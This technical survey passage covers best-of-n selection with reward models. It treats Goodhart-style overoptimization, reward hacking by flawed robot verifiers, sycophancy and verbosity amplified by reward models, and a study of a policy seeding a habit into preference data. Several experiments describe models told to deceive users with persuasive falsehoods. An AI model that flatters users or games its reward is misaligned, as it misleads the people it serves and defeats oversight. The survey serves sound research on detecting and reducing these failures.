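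The peak gold reward is predicted to grow linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the dataset. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for linear growth in √M and 57.1% for linear growth in M. Under the fitted curve, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three-quarters as much gold reward as doubling it from 600 to 1,200.

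The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for very slow growth. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and a statistical test could not distinguish its fit from that of √(log M). When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted this proxy slightly better. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better. The gold rewards were also not really Gaussian. On four prompts that the paper examines, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

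This theory can explain why the gold reward plateaus, but not why it falls. The upper bound stops rising once K exceeds log(1+2pM). In the construction that nearly attains this bound, the proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, so a higher average score always means a higher average gold reward.

### Signal and noise in the winning score

A Gaussian example shows how much of a high proxy score comes from the gold reward. Suppose that, for one prompt, the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The noise is any part of the score unrelated to the gold reward, so it could include a consistent preference for bulleted lists if lists don't affect quality.

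Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average maximum of n standard Gaussian draws:

$$m_n \approx \big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4.$$

The expected maximum of n standard normal draws, $m_n$, is 1.77 at n = 16 and 3.24 at n = 1,000. Gold reward and noise each have variance 1, and their variances add, so the proxy score has a standard deviation of √2 and the winner's average proxy score is √2 times $m_n$. Because the two variances are equal, gold reward and noise each contribute half of that average.

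| n | Top score, in standard deviations of the proxy | Proxy score of the winner | Part from gold reward | Part from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

In general, the share of the gain that comes from the gold reward is the gold reward's variance divided by the proxy score's variance, which equals the square of the correlation r between the two scores. According to the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, two Gaussian scores with correlation r put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. In the example r is 0.71, so the proxy agrees with the gold reward on 75% of pairs. The share of the winner's gain that comes from the gold reward would be 65% at 80% agreement and only 35% at 70%.

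As n grows, the response with the highest proxy score becomes less likely to have the highest gold reward in the pool. The correlation between the two scores has to be about 0.83 at n = 16 and 0.90 at n = 64 for an even chance that the same response ranks first on both. Selection still works, though, because the average gold reward of the selected response rises with n.

### What makes the gold reward fall

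In the Gaussian example, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy score however large n becomes, so it cannot fall. Gao and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that something else must have caused the falls in their experiments.

Let g(s) be the average gold reward of the base policy's responses with proxy score s. Best-of-n selects only by proxy score, so winners with score s also have an average gold reward of g(s). Raising n moves the winner's score upwards, so if g never decreases, the winner's average gold reward cannot decrease either. It can fall only if there is a range of high scores in which responses are worse, on average, than those that score a little lower.

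The gold reward can fall as n grows even if the proxy's error is independent of quality. Suppose the proxy matches the gold reward perfectly, except that one response in a thousand, chosen without regard to quality, gets 20 extra points. At n = 16 the bonus hardly matters, and the average gold gain is 1.74 standard deviations. The gain peaks at about 2.3 a little above n = 100. At n = 1,000, 63% of pools contain at least one response with the bonus, which is selected however bad it is, and the average gain drops to 1.37. At n = 3,000 it is 0.89. Beyond that it recovers, because pools now contain several responses with the bonus, and the one with the highest gold reward is selected.

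Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied very strong selection in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the proxy as true value plus error, keep only the responses above a score threshold, and prove what happens to the average true value as the threshold rises without end. If the error is independent and its tail thins out faster than any exponential, as a Gaussian's does, the average keeps growing, provided that true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not very rare, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average returns to that of the base policy. This happens because almost every very high score is then due to an enormous error, which carries no information about quality.

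Thomas and Kwa point out, in a discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the post from which the paper grew, that independent error can undo the gains of selection but cannot make the selected responses worse than ordinary samples. They can be worse only if the error depends on the true value. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is better at any length, and selection will eventually favour answers that are too long. The proxy's largest errors then occur mostly on bad responses.

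Dependence between the error and the true value can also limit how much selection improves true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 for responses whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average, and is zero for all others. The proxy is therefore exactly right about excellent responses and unbiased about mediocre ones. Yet a score above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error as from a response whose true value exceeds 5. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the responses above it therefore levels off. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it works out to 1, because mediocre responses near the top of their range need the smallest errors to pass. If the error had standard deviation 2 for every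 response, the average true value would grow without bound.

Drawing more samples can also reduce accuracy when answers are simply right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that this can happen with Gaussian scores if the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct ones, and it uses the shape of the score distributions to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples. Suppose half the answers are correct, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Then 62% of answers scoring above 1 are correct, but only 6% of those scoring above 4 are.

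Researchers have not settled which mechanism caused the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. They conclude that dependence between error and true value is the more likely explanation, as Gao and colleagues also think. But 16,000 samples give little evidence about rarer responses, and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the one Kwa and colleagues tested.

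*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimization does nothing for the true goal, from a strong one, in which it does damage. A weak correlation between proxy and gold rewards among the highest-scoring responses is a reason to check the average gold reward there, but it isn't evidence that the gold reward has fallen. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a benign case in which this correlation vanishes while the goal still reaches its maximum. If all the top responses are excellent, there may be little left for the proxy to rank correctly.

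### Robot actions with errors added on purpose

In a physical simulation, researchers can measure what happens instead of relying on a second reward model, and they can add known errors to the scores. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, did both with a simulated robot arm. The base policy, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision it proposed between 1 and 75 short action sequences. A verifier, serving as the reward model, simulated the next five control steps of each proposal and scored it for safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot carried out the first five steps of the highest-scoring proposal and then planned again.

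The 60 test cases included placing objects without touching obstacles or a simulated human hand. Khattar and colleagues ran each case ten times for every setting. They compared an accurate verifier with three flawed ones:

- **Position noise:** each coordinate of an object's predicted position had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm.
- **Under-responsive dynamics:** the verifier's simulated arm reacted too weakly to commands.
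- **Over-responsive dynamics:** the simulated arm reacted too strongly.

The errors affected only the scores, and the chosen actions ran in the accurate simulator. An episode counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

| Verifier | n | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
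| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Under-responsive | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Over-responsive | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Selection with the accurate verifier more than halved the violation rate. Most of that benefit disappeared with the flawed verifiers, but the averages at n = 75 were still no worse than with no selection. Pooled over the three errors, the safe completion rate was 47.0% and the violation rate was 9.1%.

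The clear reversals occurred in particular groups of tasks. With over-responsive dynamics, safe completion on five human-safety tasks fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When Khattar and colleagues increased the number of runs per task from 10 to 18, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. On a soda-can handover task with position noise, safe completions fell from five in ten at n = 5 to one in ten at n = 75. On a banana-placing task with an under-responsive verifier, the robot finished every time, but runs with a violation rose from four in ten at n = 5 to eight in ten at n = 50.

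Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, and with 60 cases and three kinds of error, some large swings would appear by chance. The average proxy score in the human-safety group also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so this is not a clear case of overoptimization. A frying-pan task with position noise is closer to a clear case. From n = 5 to n = 75, the proxy score of the selected actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Hardly any runs succeeded at either n, whereas the robot could complete the task every time with an accurate verifier.

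The individual decisions give better evidence about the mechanism. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions made under position noise. For each decision, they looked at the first n proposals, kept those the verifier predicted to be safe, and picked the one with the best progress score. The number of unsafe picks rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Part of this rise may be due to counting more decisions at n = 75, since 268 decisions were left out at n = 5 because no proposal was predicted to be safe, and none were left out at n = 75. The number of unsafe actions that the verifier had predicted to be safe also rose under both kinds of dynamics error, where the total number of decisions barely changed.

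For some errors, soft best-of-n did better than always taking the highest-scoring proposal. With over-responsive dynamics, it raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. One would expect this if the highest score was often an overestimate.

These results don't carry over directly to a single best-of-75 choice of text. An episode can contain up to 40 decisions, each with its own selection, so the total divergence from the base policy can reach about 133 nats instead of 3.3. A mistake can also leave the robot with worse choices later.

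### Reading the winner at different values of n

Gao and colleagues print the answers that a small proxy with 12 million parameters chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single random draw was a confused passage about mussels. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", the usual answer. At n = 30 it was a sentence about stirring liquids. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a much lower gold score. A definition of a bore hole won at n = 3,000 and n = 10,000, and a definition of a pothole won at n = 30,000.

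Every winner on this list from n = 100 onwards is a full sentence that says what something is, so the proxy may reward the form of a definition more than the right answer. The winner at n = 10 does not show this pattern. The pothole definition also has the highest gold score on the list, above the sponge, so the gold model may have had some of the same bias.

One question is not enough to locate the n at which the reward model's errors start to lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues note that gold scores on individual questions don't follow the smooth curve seen in the averages. The top-scoring sample also changes at irregular intervals. When new samples triple the size of the pool, the previous top sample keeps its place a third of the time, as it did in three of the nine steps in this list.

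If a reward model agrees with the gold reward on clearly more than 75% of pairs, the winners at small n, averaged over many prompts, mostly show what it gets right. For the hypothetical proxy whose gold reward peaks at n = 64, the gold reward has made 94% of its maximum gain by n = 16. A feature that is much more common among those winners than among ordinary samples probably scores higher under the gold reward too, although it could be a harmless preference that happens to accompany good answers. Between n = 64 and n = 1,000, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls, so a feature that becomes more common among the winners over that range is more likely to be an error.

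It helps to compare winners at several values of n from the same pools, instead of reading only those at the largest n. A feature that becomes common at small n and then levels off needs a different explanation from one that appears only at n = 1,000, though the latter may just be rare in the base policy. The reward model's errors may begin to dominate at a very small n if it was trained on only a few thousand comparisons, or if the mistake it scores highest is also the base policy's most common answer.

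## Sycophancy and verbosity: one pool scored by two reward models

If 40% of the winners at n = 32 flatter the user, the reward model may score flattery highly, or the base policy may produce mostly flattering responses. Scoring the same pool with a second reward model helps distinguish these explanations. The responses are identical, so any difference between the two sets of winners comes from the scores. Sharma and colleagues made this comparison using the Claude 2 reward model in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

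### One reward model, with and without a request for the truth

Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They measured three forms of it:

- Feedback sycophancy: a user asks for comments on an argument and mentions liking or disliking it. The measure is how far the user's opinion changes the tone of the comments.
- Answer sycophancy: a user asks a factual question and tentatively suggests an answer. The measure is the change in accuracy.
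- Mimicry sycophancy: a user asks for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet. The measure is how often the response repeats the error without naming the right one.

The pools of 32 responses came from a "helpful-only" version of Claude 1.3. The second scorer was the Claude 2 reward model itself, with two extra turns placed before each conversation. For the feedback task, the user first asks for accurate, objective comments that ignore the user's own opinions, and the assistant agrees. Only the reward model received the extra turns, so the responses stayed the same.

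Selecting with the ordinary reward model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy on balance, but it consistently left more sycophancy than selecting with the truth-prompted version. The ordinary model's results alone would not have revealed this gap. Comparing the two models' selections showed that the pools contained less sycophantic responses that the ordinary model did not select.

Best-of-n selection can reduce sycophancy even when the reward model rewards agreement with the user. Suppose the reward model gives two points for a correct answer and one for agreement. When the user is wrong, a correction scores two points and agreement scores one, so selection favours the correction. Without the point for agreement, the gap would be two points and selection would favour corrections more strongly. The change in sycophancy from n = 1 to n = 32 reflects only the net effect, so it can't show whether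 the reward model rewards agreement.

The difference between the scorers has another possible explanation. The extra turns tell the assistant to ignore the user's opinions, so a response that defers to those opinions now breaks an instruction. Perhaps the ordinary reward model is neutral about agreement and the prompted version penalizes it.

The training data give some reason to think that the ordinary model rewards agreement with the user. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset that was part of the reward model's training data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response annotators chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

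Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same dataset in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that the preference for agreement was modest and often appropriate. In 18,060 comparisons, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. This 10.6-point gap widened to 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and narrowed to 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to score agreement highly in general, because the user may have been right in most of the examples where the more agreeable response won.

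It therefore helps to include some prompts where the user is right. If agreement becomes more common among the winners only for those prompts, the reward model is probably rewarding accuracy.

### How the base rate affects the comparison

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact expression for the change that selection makes. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u(y)$ be the response's position in the base policy's score ranking. The share of winners with the feature exceeds the base rate by

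$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y),\,u(y)^{n-1}\big) = n\,p(1-p)\,(a_1 - a_0).$$

The covariance is over the base policy's responses, p is the base rate, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the averages of $u^{n-1}$ among responses with and without the feature.

At n = 2, these averages are just average positions. Suppose sycophantic responses rank 0.2 higher on average than the others. If half of the base policy's responses are sycophantic, 60% of the winners will be. If only 5% are, 6.9% of the winners will be. The scoring gap is the same in both cases, but the increase from 5% to 6.9% would be hard to notice.

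When two reward models score the same pool, $p(1-p)$ is the same for both, so only the gap $a_1 - a_0$ can make their winners differ. But for any fixed n, that difference shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so two reward models may choose equally sycophantic winners because nearly every response in the pool was sycophantic.

The comparison should also use the same n for both scorers, because the direction of the effect can reverse as n grows. Shapira and colleagues construct such a reversal for a trained policy, and their example carries over to best-of-n. Suppose 50% of responses agree with the user and score 1, 45% are ordinary corrections that score 0, and 5% are excellent corrections that score 2. The share of selected responses that agree with the user rises from 50% at n = 1 to 77% at n = 4, then falls to 44% at n = 16 and 4% at n = 64.

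### 4,096 responses from a policy told to deceive

Sharma and colleagues ran a second, harder test with 266 common misconceptions. They told the helpful-only model to deceive people with subtle, persuasive arguments, and drew 4,096 responses for each misconception. The reward model scored each response as a reply to a user who had stated the misconception and asked for a comment. They counted a response as truthful if Claude 2 judged that it clearly refuted the misconception.

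They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The easiest level includes "climate change is a hoax" and the hardest includes "the sun is yellow when viewed from space".

The experiment compared the ordinary and truth-prompted reward models with an ideal scorer, which always selects a truthful response if the pool contains one. Selecting with the ordinary model reduced sycophancy, but less than selecting with the truth-prompted model and much less than selecting with the ideal scorer. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses the ordinary model selected at n = 4,096 were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal scorer.

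The ideal scorer fails only when the pool contains no truthful response. Its failure rate therefore depends on the base policy and on n, and is the lowest that any reward model could achieve with the same pools. If none of 4,096 responses refutes a misconception, we can be 95% confident that the policy refutes it less than about 0.07% of the time.

The ideal scorer's result shows that a truthful response was available for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. The ordinary reward model selected one for about 25%, so it failed in about two-thirds of the cases where it could have succeeded. Each level has only about 33 misconceptions, so these percentages represent roughly 8 successes, 17 failures and 8 cases with no truthful response to select.

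The truth-prompted version is the same network with the same knowledge, so ignorance of the facts can't explain why the ordinary version did worse, though it may explain part of the gap that remains between the truth-prompted version and the ideal scorer. Claude 2 gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so the hardest level contains most of the claims it was seriously unsure about. Some of those are disputed rather than plainly false, such as "learning music helps boost your thinking".

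Another possible reason is that the available truthful responses were bad. They came from a model that was trying to deceive, so a refutation may have been accidental or confused. A reward model could reasonably give such a response a low score for its writing.

The ideal scorer's results also depend on Claude 2's labels. If Claude 2 wrongly labelled one sycophantic response in a thousand as a refutation, 98% of pools of 4,096 would contain at least one such mistake, which would count as a success for the ideal scorer. Such errors would make the ideal scorer look better than it should, and the ordinary reward model look worse by comparison.

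A smaller pool limits a reward model more because it is less likely to contain a truthful response. If one response in a thousand is truthful, only 6% of pools of 64 contain one, so a reward model that ignored truth would look almost as good as an ideal scorer.

*Skill-RM* (2026) uses the same baseline for ordinary answer selection. It compares several scorers on fixed pools of answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a random choice and an ideal choice among ten as reference points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its method scored 97.8%, a simpler baseline 97.7% and the ideal scorer 97.9%. This range is too narrow to distinguish a good scorer from a mediocre one. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the ideal scorer was far ahead, so the pools contained better answers that the other scorers missed.

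### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also found that the reward model scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the sycophantic response, but the sycophantic response still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

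The 95% is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the sycophantic response was a full paragraph and the bare correction was one short sentence. A reward model that favoured detailed answers would give much the same result.

The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, but it still favours the sycophantic responses. Sharma and colleagues wanted to imitate what a highly capable but sycophantic model might write, so they chose each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 according to another reward model, the one used to train the helpful-only model. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The 45% therefore shows that the reward model is vulnerable to polished falsehoods, but the figure would probably be lower if both responses were equally polished.

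People had similar trouble. Five crowd workers judged each pair without fact-checking tools. They tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. Part of the reward model's weakness may therefore come from the human judgments it learned to predict.

### Changing the base policy

The reward model selected a sycophantic response for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions in the best-of-n test, but it scored a sycophantic response above an explained correction for only 45% of them in the direct comparison. This is probably because a model told to refute the misconception wrote the corrections in the direct comparison, while the best-of-n test could select a truthful response only if a model told to do the opposite produced one. The choice of base policy can therefore make a reward model look considerably better or worse.

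Papadatos and Freedman changed both the base policy and the reward model in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They used OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, to generate up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and selected among the comments with UltraRM, an open reward model. Feedback sycophancy rose with n. They note that it also rose under best-of-n in earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, unlike the other two forms of sycophancy.

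They then subtracted a penalty from UltraRM's score, using a small classifier trained to detect sycophancy in the reward model's internal activations. With the penalized score, sycophancy fell as n grew. So OpenChat-3.5 was already writing less sycophantic comments, and the rise in sycophancy came from how UltraRM ranked them. The two studies use different reward models and different base policies, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

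Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preference carries over from one base policy to another. For each question that included a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They used two language models so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for three open reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

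They then ran best-of-n with a separate base policy. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. Average sycophancy can therefore fall even when selection increases it on a third of the prompts. This may partly explain the mixed effects Sharma and colleagues found, and it is a good reason to plot results separately for different groups of prompts.

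Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the first step. They produced the two kinds of response by giving the generators different instructions, so the agreeing responses may also have been more encouraging or less hedged, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that style. But the scores also predicted what happened with the separate base policy, so the style of the instructed responses is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

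### Original and edited versions of one reward model

The clearest recent example combines both controls. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) scored the same pools with three versions of one reward model, and repeated the test with two base policies. The versions differ only in the reward head, the final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response, $h$, into a score, $w \cdot h + b$.

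BiasReducer first estimates the direction $C$ in which the representation changes as a feature such as length increases. It then reduces the weight that the score gives to that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

At λ = 1, the new score has no linear correlation with the learned measure of the feature on the training data. For each feature, the method uses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than two percentage points. The method covers seven features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. One version applies a single edit, and the other combines up to four.

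The reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, strongly favored long answers. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs in which the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and had at least as much formatting. The original model scored the chosen response higher in only 20% of these pairs, and the version with up to four edits did so in 56%.

Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each best-of-n winner from 1 to 10 and judged whether it was unnecessarily verbose. Each cell below gives the winners' average quality, the share judged verbose and the average word count.

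| Base policy | n | Original head | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84; 65%; 246 | 4.93; 56%; 226 | 4.97; 55%; 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82; 64%; 253 | 4.86; 57%; 227 | 4.85; 55%; 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96; 65%; 265 | 5.10; 59%; 238 | 4.97; 59%; 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16 | 4.16; 70%; 263 | 4.36; 61%; 232 | 4.39; 57%; 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64 | 4.54; 72%; 263 | 4.53; 62%; 225 | 4.58; 57%; 218 |
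| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 256 | 4.43; 74%; 267 | 4.56; 66%; 232 | 4.49; 62%; 225 |

With the original head and Qwen3-4B, the share of verbose winners barely changes between n = 16 and n = 256. The version with up to four edits selects verbose responses 6 to 10 percentage points less often from the same pools. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the difference is 12 to 15 points. A nearly constant share therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model is indifferent to verbosity.

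Changing the head also affected length more than drawing more samples did. Raising n from 16 to 256 increased the bound on the KL divergence from 1.8 to 4.5 nats, but lengthened the original head's winners by only 19 words for Qwen3-4B and 4 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Using up to four edits shortened the winners by 25 to 45 words at the same n. Much of the preference was already visible at n = 16, but only with a second scorer for comparison.

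The edited heads usually did slightly better on quality, but by no more than 0.23 points. Some of these differences are probably noise, since quality with the original head on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose by 0.38 between n = 16 and n = 64 and then fell by 0.11. Still, the results suggest that shorter winners were no worse.

The edits may also have changed more than the named features. The learned measures for this reward model had an average correlation, across the features, of only 0.58 with the text measurements they were meant to track. An edit aimed at length could therefore also remove some of the reward for detail. Paired edits of the responses would test more directly what the reward model scores.

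The table shows that the original head selects more verbose responses than the edited ones. Because Liu and colleagues give no best-of-n results for n = 1, it doesn't show whether the original head selects more verbose responses than the base policy writes by default. Adding a randomly chosen response from each pool would show this with almost no extra work.

For reinforcement learning with the same reward model, they do report how verbose the models were before training, measured on 100 held-out prompts. Qwen3-4B's responses were unnecessarily verbose 53% of the time before training, 74% after training with the original head, and 58% after training with up to four edits. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rate was 66% before training, 70% with the original head, and 55% with the edits.

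The sycophancy results also come from training, not the fixed pools. Sycophantic responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 6% to 11% with the original head and fell to 3% with the edited one. For Qwen3-4B, they rose from 6% to 8% with the original head and fell to 4% with the edited one. On 100 prompts, the difference between 8% and 4% is four responses, which could easily be chance.

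## Testing whether a common feature is a real preference

Scoring one pool with two reward models can show that their preferences differ, but not which property of the text the scores depend on. A feature can become common among the winners because it raises the reward model's score, or because the base policy tends to write it in responses that score well for some other reason. If careful answers also tend to be long and full of headings, a reward model whose scores depend only on carefulness will select long answers full of headings.

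### A keyword that earns nothing

Suppose a base policy writes a careful answer 20% of the time and a careless one 80% of the time. A keyword appears in 60% of the careful answers and 10% of the careless ones, so its base rate is 20%. A reward model gives careful answers 1 point and careless answers 0, ignores the keyword, and breaks ties at random. Best-of-n returns a careful answer unless all n draws are careless, which happens with probability $0.8^n$. The share of winners with the keyword is therefore $0.1 + 0.5(1 - 0.8^n)$.

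The last column of the table is for another reward model, which scores care the same way but subtracts 0.3 points if the keyword appears.

| n | Careful winners | Winners with the keyword, if it has no effect on the score | Winners with the keyword, if it costs 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 40% | 31% |
| 8 | 83% | 52% | 35% |
| 16 | 97% | 59% | 24% |
| 64 | about 100% | 60% | 0.5% |

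When the reward model gives the keyword no weight, the share of winners containing it still triples. Someone who reads the winners will probably list the keyword as something the model rewards. Even when the model penalises the keyword, the share rises at first, because careful answers are scarce and most of them contain it. The share falls only once the pools are large enough to include a careful answer without the keyword.

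Comparing average scores gives the same wrong impression. The indifferent model gives answers with the keyword an average of 0.6 and answers without it 0.1. The model with the penalty gives them 0.3 and 0.1, so the keyword seems to add 0.2 points when it actually subtracts 0.3. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) warn in *RATE* that such a comparison can show a large effect even if the reward model is completely insensitive to the feature. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the error comes from how the base policy writes. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the change in a feature's share has the same limitation, because it depends on how highly responses with the feature rank, whatever the reason.

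A paired edit avoids the problem by changing the feature and leaving the rest of the response alone. Adding the keyword to a careless answer changes the score by 0 with the indifferent model and by −0.3 with the other. Averaged over many prompts and responses, this difference is what statisticians call the average treatment effect:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\big].$$

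The pool still shows that a developer who uses best-of-16 with this base policy will get the keyword in 59% of answers, regardless of the result of a paired edit. But with a base policy whose careful answers don't favour the keyword, the indifferent model would leave the keyword's share unchanged.

### A base policy that writes "AI" in its better answers

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a base policy with this kind of correlation to study a weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators usually compare responses written by the same model that is about to be trained. If that model puts a habit into its better responses, annotators will choose those responses for their quality, and the habit will enter the preference data with them.

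They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on responses written by GPT-4.1-mini. For prompts containing the phrase "can you", half of the training responses were accurate and safe and used the word "AI" often. The other half were unhelpful and harmful and never used the word. For other prompts, all the training responses were of the second kind. The resulting policy wrote "AI" in 42.4% of its responses to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of those to prompts without it. When GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each prompt from best to worst, responses with "AI" had an average rank of 1.73, compared with 2.59 for the rest.

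Hahm and colleagues then trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's rankings and used it for best-of-n on 500 prompts. The share of winners containing "AI" rose from 20% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 16. The share also rose with four reward models that other developers had trained on unrelated data.

The test of whether the reward models favoured the word "AI" itself used 1,000 new prompts, with two responses to each from GPT-4.1-mini. The two responses were meant to be the same except that one used "AI" frequently. The table compares their scores with those of the responses sampled during best-of-n. Each reward model has its own scale, so the gaps are comparable only within a row.

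| Reward model | Pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher | Average gap in the pairs | Average gap among sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the affected data | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The four outside models scored the "AI" version lower in most pairs, although Hahm and colleagues call these models unbiased. The scores were probably lower because forcing an irrelevant word into an answer makes it worse. GPT-4.1 also preferred the version without the word in 79.4% of the pairs used to check this. Among the sampled responses, the gap reverses for all four models. The responses without "AI" there were usually ones that the base policy had learned to make unhelpful or harmful, which lowered their scores far more than the awkward word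 lowered the scores of the others.

The sampled gaps may be somewhat distorted because they average raw scores over different prompts. Responses with "AI" came disproportionately from prompts with "can you", and responses to those prompts may have scored higher or lower in general. But selection compares responses only within a prompt, and it also favoured "AI", so the mix of prompts can't fully explain the gaps.

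SARM provides a useful check because Hahm and colleagues also used it with two base policies that they had fine-tuned on ordinary chat data. Between n = 4 and n = 16, the share of winners containing "AI" fell from 15.6% to 13.4% with Qwen3-4B and from 17.6% to 14.8% with Llama-3.2-3B, as expected from the pairs. Hahm and colleagues don't give the share at n = 1. In a separate training experiment, the same two policies started at 10.0% and 11.0%, so the share may have risen before it fell, as in the last column of the keyword example. One possible reason is that polite refusals often begin "As an AI".

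### When the preference is real

The reward model trained on the affected data favoured the word "AI", although GPT-4.1 did not. In 41.21% of the reward model's training comparisons, only the preferred response contained "AI", while only the rejected response did in 0.12%. Human annotators produced the same pattern in a survey covering 993 prompts, where only the best response contained "AI" 36.05% of the time and only the worst did 1.31% of the time.

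Yet most of this model's gap among sampled responses also seems to come from quality. The word "AI" added 0.61 points in the pairs, about 7% of the 8.48-point gap. Subtracting 0.61 from the score of every response with "AI" and ranking the pools again would probably leave most winners unchanged. This calculation is easy for anyone with a scored pool and an estimate from paired edits, but it assumes that the word has a similar effect in every response. The pairs contained only competent answers, so its effect in bad ones is uncertain.

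A real preference matters because it can carry over to other base policies. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the affected data and used them for reinforcement learning with the two policies fine-tuned on ordinary chat. At the point where training had improved the responses most, Qwen3-4B used "AI" in 21.4% of its responses, up from 10.0% before training, and Llama-3.2-3B used it in 15.0%, up from 11.0%. They also mixed ordinary preference data with comparisons in which only the preferred response contained the word. Making these comparisons 5% of the mix was enough for best-of-n to amplify the word about as much as it did with the original dataset.

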